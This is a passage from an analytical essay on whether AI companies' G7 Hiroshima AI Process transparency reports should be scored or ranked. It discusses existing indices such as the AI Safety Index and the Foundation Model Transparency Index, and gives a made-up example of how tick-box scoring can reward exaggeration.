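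A company could therefore use much of the same evidence for its Hiroshima report and for EU compliance, and false evidence would be riskier if the Commission might examine it. Readers of the Hiroshima reports might never see the results, though, because the EU process is not public in the same way. The Hiroshima scheme also now welcomes organisations that only use other companies' models, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't reach them.

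Authorities that police deceptive business practices could act on the reports themselves, as Ema and colleagues propose. Where national law allows, they could compel a company to produce evidence and punish it for a false claim. But like the OECD in the Medicare case, they would find it very hard to prove that a company broke a promise to share information "when appropriate."

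## Should the companies' reports be compared, scored or ranked?

At a meeting at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented draft criteria for ranking the first Hiroshima reports, along with a sample ranking. Most of the company staff they had interviewed attended, as did government officials and academics, and some participants objected strongly.

Afterwards the researchers advised against ranking. They warned audit firms, rating agencies and the press that superficial scores could undermine transparency. But they want the reports to be easier to compare. They plan a glossary, because companies use words such as "safety" and "quality" to mean different things.

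They are probably right on both points. Readers need to be able to compare companies, but a ranking based on unchecked answers could easily put the wrong company on top.

### The objections to ranking

Companies differ in what they do and who their reports are for. A phone company that buys its AI models can't say much about training data, and a low mark for that would be unfair. Ema and colleagues say that any evaluation should allow for differences in industry structure and culture. Such differences are a good reason not to compare OpenAI with a preparatory school, but they matter less when comparing OpenAI with Google.

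Participants also thought that ranking could "penalise honesty," according to the OECD. If a company admits that it doesn't test for some risk, it may score lower than a rival that doesn't test for it either but avoids the subject. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a poor rank can stop reporting.

Even the companies that stayed might write their reports to raise their scores. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Suppose a scorer gives a point for each kind of red-teaming a company ticks. At first the points might be a fair guide to how seriously companies test their models. Once customers start choosing suppliers by the score, each company has a reason to run the cheapest exercise that justifies another tick. The score then becomes a worse guide to the testing, even if no company lies.

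These are reasonable worries, but the people who raised them weren't a neutral group. Seven of the 11 organisations in the interviews were Japanese and four American, and all had already chosen to report. Most of the interviewees would also have had their own work ranked. The meeting's rules kept comments anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the objections came from companies with strong or weak reports. Ema and colleagues don't mention any customers or campaigners at the meeting.

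The OECD's claim of "broad agreement" that transparency should not become a competitive ranking exercise goes further than the evidence from Ema and colleagues, who reported objections from some of the people at one meeting. The OECD may have heard the same view elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many organisations shared it.

### What companies and customers lose without comparison

A company with unusually good safety practices gets little credit for them if readers can't see that they are better than a rival's. Bogen and colleagues think this may discourage companies that want to report for the sake of their reputation. Filing a report at all can set a company apart at first, but later the reports need to be comparable enough for readers to tell the best companies from those with a lot to improve.

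Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparison if it would expose gaps in what they do. This may also explain the objections in Tokyo, since a company that opposes ranking because it expects to do badly would probably still say its reason is that rankings are crude.

Industry has publicly been more favourable to comparison than the Tokyo meeting suggests. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the OECD, welcomed the framework in April 2025. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes a common format that companies use voluntarily and at their own discretion, and says that this can "facilitate comparability." It doesn't mention scores or ranks. But giving companies discretion makes their reports harder to compare, as the differences in scope among the first reports showed.

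Salesforce goes further, claiming that the scheme is turning transparency into a competitive advantage. In the July 2026 article on the OECD website, Paula Goldman, the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, calls for a common framework and language for trusted AI. An earlier Salesforce post, *Building a responsible AI future*, says business customers "require" trust and responsibility when they adopt AI.

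A company probably can't have this advantage without some form of comparison. A customer might prefer Salesforce because it has filed a report and a rival hasn't, but once the rival files too, the customer needs to see that Salesforce's practices are better. It can do this by reading both companies' answers to the same question, without a published ranking. Salesforce's argument therefore supports making reports comparable, but not necessarily scoring them.

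### What outside scorers already do

The OECD doesn't score the reports, but it can't stop anyone else from doing so. At least one index already gives companies credit for filing one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. It wants to make their safety practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards," according to its summary of the July 2026 edition. For that edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

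One of the indicators in the full Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is whether a company has submitted a Hiroshima report:

| Entry in the index | Companies |
|---|---|
| Substantive submission | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| No submission | Meta, xAI, Mistral |
| No submission (not based in a G7 nation) | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |

The note about the three Chinese companies is a little misleading, because companies from outside the G7 can report, and India's Infosys has done so in both rounds. "Substantive" is also generous. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it relied on the first-round reports, and Anthropic's mostly referred readers to the company's website. Anthropic's report still got the same entry as OpenAI's, which was three times as long. The indicator shows whether a company took part, not how good its answers were.

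The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Scoring a company therefore doesn't remove the need to check its claims.

The ranking also depends on the scorer's priorities. Alibaba Cloud finished sixth and xAI seventh. Alibaba got a C- on current harms and xAI an F, but on risk assessment xAI got a D- and Alibaba an F. A reader who cares mainly about risk assessment would put xAI ahead. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Someone who disagrees with that call wouldn't want the indicator counted.

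The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and scores only how much companies disclose about their foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering matters such as training data, energy use and protection for whistleblowers. A company gets a point for disclosing the required information. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and then discussed their disagreements.

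The average score on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM has never filed a Hiroshima report, so whether a company takes part in the scheme is a poor guide to how open it is.

Wan and colleagues have also had to tighten criteria that were too easy to meet. In earlier editions, any clear description of a model's capabilities earned credit, even an incomplete one, so a company could get credit for saying that a language model did "text generation." To get credit in the 2025 edition, a company must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to improve. Anyone scoring the Hiroshima reports would probably have to keep tightening the criteria in the same way.

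The companies had a chance to respond to their draft scores, and on average each clarified or corrected about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Someone who scored the Hiroshima reports without contacting the companies could make many similar mistakes. But companies that put more effort into the process tend to score higher, so the index partly measures how much staff time they spend on it.

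### Does scoring drive companies away?

The transparency index at first seems to support those who said scoring would discourage companies from reporting. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports. In 2025 they contacted 23, and only seven did. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the project, gives this as a fall from 74% to 30%.

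But the researchers changed several things at once. They approached a different set of companies, including Chinese developers for the first time. They also made the form harder. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Among the companies that declined, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. None of the three cited a fear of being ranked, although a company with that fear might not admit it.

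Scoring may have encouraged disclosure at first, even if it put some companies off later. In 2023 the team scored ten companies using only public information, and the average was a poor 37. The 14 companies that supplied reports in 2024 knew that their scores would be public, and some had already received a bad one. On average, they made new information public on 16.6 indicators.

The safety index offers less evidence. Five of the nine companies answered its survey in 2026. xAI didn't, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell from D to F. It isn't clear why xAI stopped answering. The F can't be the reason, because it came afterwards, but earlier grades might be.

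These figures can't show why companies left or stayed. To find out, someone would have to make the same request to similar companies, tell only half that they would be scored, and compare how many in each half agreed. The Hiroshima scheme has lost reporters without scoring anyone, so companies also leave for other reasons.

The scheme itself offers one piece of evidence about how scoring affects reporting. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's index was already recording which companies had filed Hiroshima reports, since neither of the two indicators added for its July 2026 edition covers those reports. Anthropic and OpenAI then reported again, while Meta and xAI still haven't reported at all. The index doesn't seem to have deterred the first two or led the other two to report. But it gives credit just for filing, so companies that report have little reason to fear it. Marks for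 the content of the answers might have a different effect.

Companies could also avoid a ranking of Hiroshima reports more easily than they can avoid either index. When Anthropic and Mistral didn't supply reports to the transparency index in 2025, Wan and colleagues scored them anyway from public sources. Anthropic's score fell five points from the year before and Mistral's fell 37. A company that doesn't file a Hiroshima report leaves nothing to score, so it avoids a bad mark unless the scorer lists it at the bottom of the table. The risk of losing volunteers is therefore probably higher for the Hiroshima scheme than the indices' record suggests.

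### How a score can reward the wrong company

A made-up example shows what could go wrong if someone scored the tick-boxes in version 2.0.

Two developers, Alder and Birch, answer a question with ten boxes, each for a different way of finding risks. Alder uses six of the methods and ticks six boxes. Birch uses four but ticks nine, counting some that it has only discussed or tried once. A scorer gives one point per tick, plus up to ten points for detail in the written answers, such as dates, results and the names of outside testers. Alder gets eight points for detail and Birch gets three.

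| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it really uses | 6 | 4 |
| Points for ticks | 6 | 9 |
| Points for detail | 8 | 3 |
| Score if only ticks count | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Score if ticks count for 80% and detail for 20% | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Score if each counts for half | 7.0 | 6.0 |

If only ticks count, Birch wins easily because it exaggerated. It still wins if ticks make up 80% of the score, but Alder wins if the two parts count equally. The order changes at 62.5%. The companies' safety work is the same in every case, and the scorer has no obvious way to decide whether 50% or 80% is right.

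The result also gives Alder a bad incentive. If it loses customers to Birch, it may tick more boxes next year. Giving more weight to detail doesn't fully solve the problem, because Birch could hire someone to write more detailed answers.

Verification would help a great deal here. If an auditor verified the ticked boxes, Birch's score for them would fall to four points, and Alder would lead on both measures and therefore overall, whatever the weights. But if two honest companies are good at different things, their order will still depend on what the scorer thinks is most important.

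### Comparing without an overall score

Some kinds of comparison avoid most of these problems. When OECD staff counted how many organisations assess whole AI agent systems, they published totals without grading anyone. Exaggeration would still inflate the totals, but no company could improve its rank by claiming another practice. However, totals don't help a customer choose between two suppliers.

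To compare the reports, readers need to see similar companies' answers to the same question side by side. Bogen and colleagues want readers to be able to filter the reports by type of organisation, size and topic. The OECD's website currently lets them filter by keyword, country and reporting period, so someone who wants to know what large model developers say about outside red-teaming still has to find the right companies and open each report.

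Birch's nine ticks would also look better than Alder's six in a side-by-side view. But without a total, a customer could more easily see how little Birch had written about them and ask for evidence before signing a contract.

Bogen and colleagues also recommend tailoring questions to each organisation's role, which version 2.0 partly does. Where answers tend to be vague, they suggest more pointed questions, such as whether the safety team is independent of the product teams, who can make decisions in high-risk situations, and what the board oversees. The answers would be useful to compare even without scores. Most readers could judge for themselves if one company named the person who can stop a release and another said that it had "robust processes."

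They would also like some quantitative measures, but numbers can look comparable when they aren't. A model that blocks 98% of attacks in an easy test may be weaker than one that blocks 80% in a hard test. The OECD would have to ask companies for results from the same test, or at least make them describe the test beside the number.

Scoring is safest when it is limited to what outsiders can check, such as whether a company published a system card for each of its models. *Silent Updates* (2026), which includes a scorecard of AI companies' public disclosures, links every score to documentary evidence and states that a low score reflects a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure and isn't evidence of misconduct. A scorer of Hiroshima reports could do both, and a company that disputed a score could then point to a document that disproved it.

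Readers can also compare a company's report with its earlier ones, which avoids the problem of companies having different business models. If a company promised a safety measure in one report and left it out of the next, a customer or journalist could ask why. Comparing 2025 with 2026 is difficult because the questionnaire changed, but later comparisons should be easier if the OECD keeps the main questions stable.

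Bogen and colleagues suggest that civil-society groups find a way to recognise companies with sufficient reporting and robust governance. A pass mark like this would avoid arguments over exact rankings. But the groups would still have to decide what counts as robust, and they couldn't responsibly award it based only on the companies' own answers. If the answers were audited, the groups could even rank large developers on a single question, such as what share of their releases outside testers had examined.
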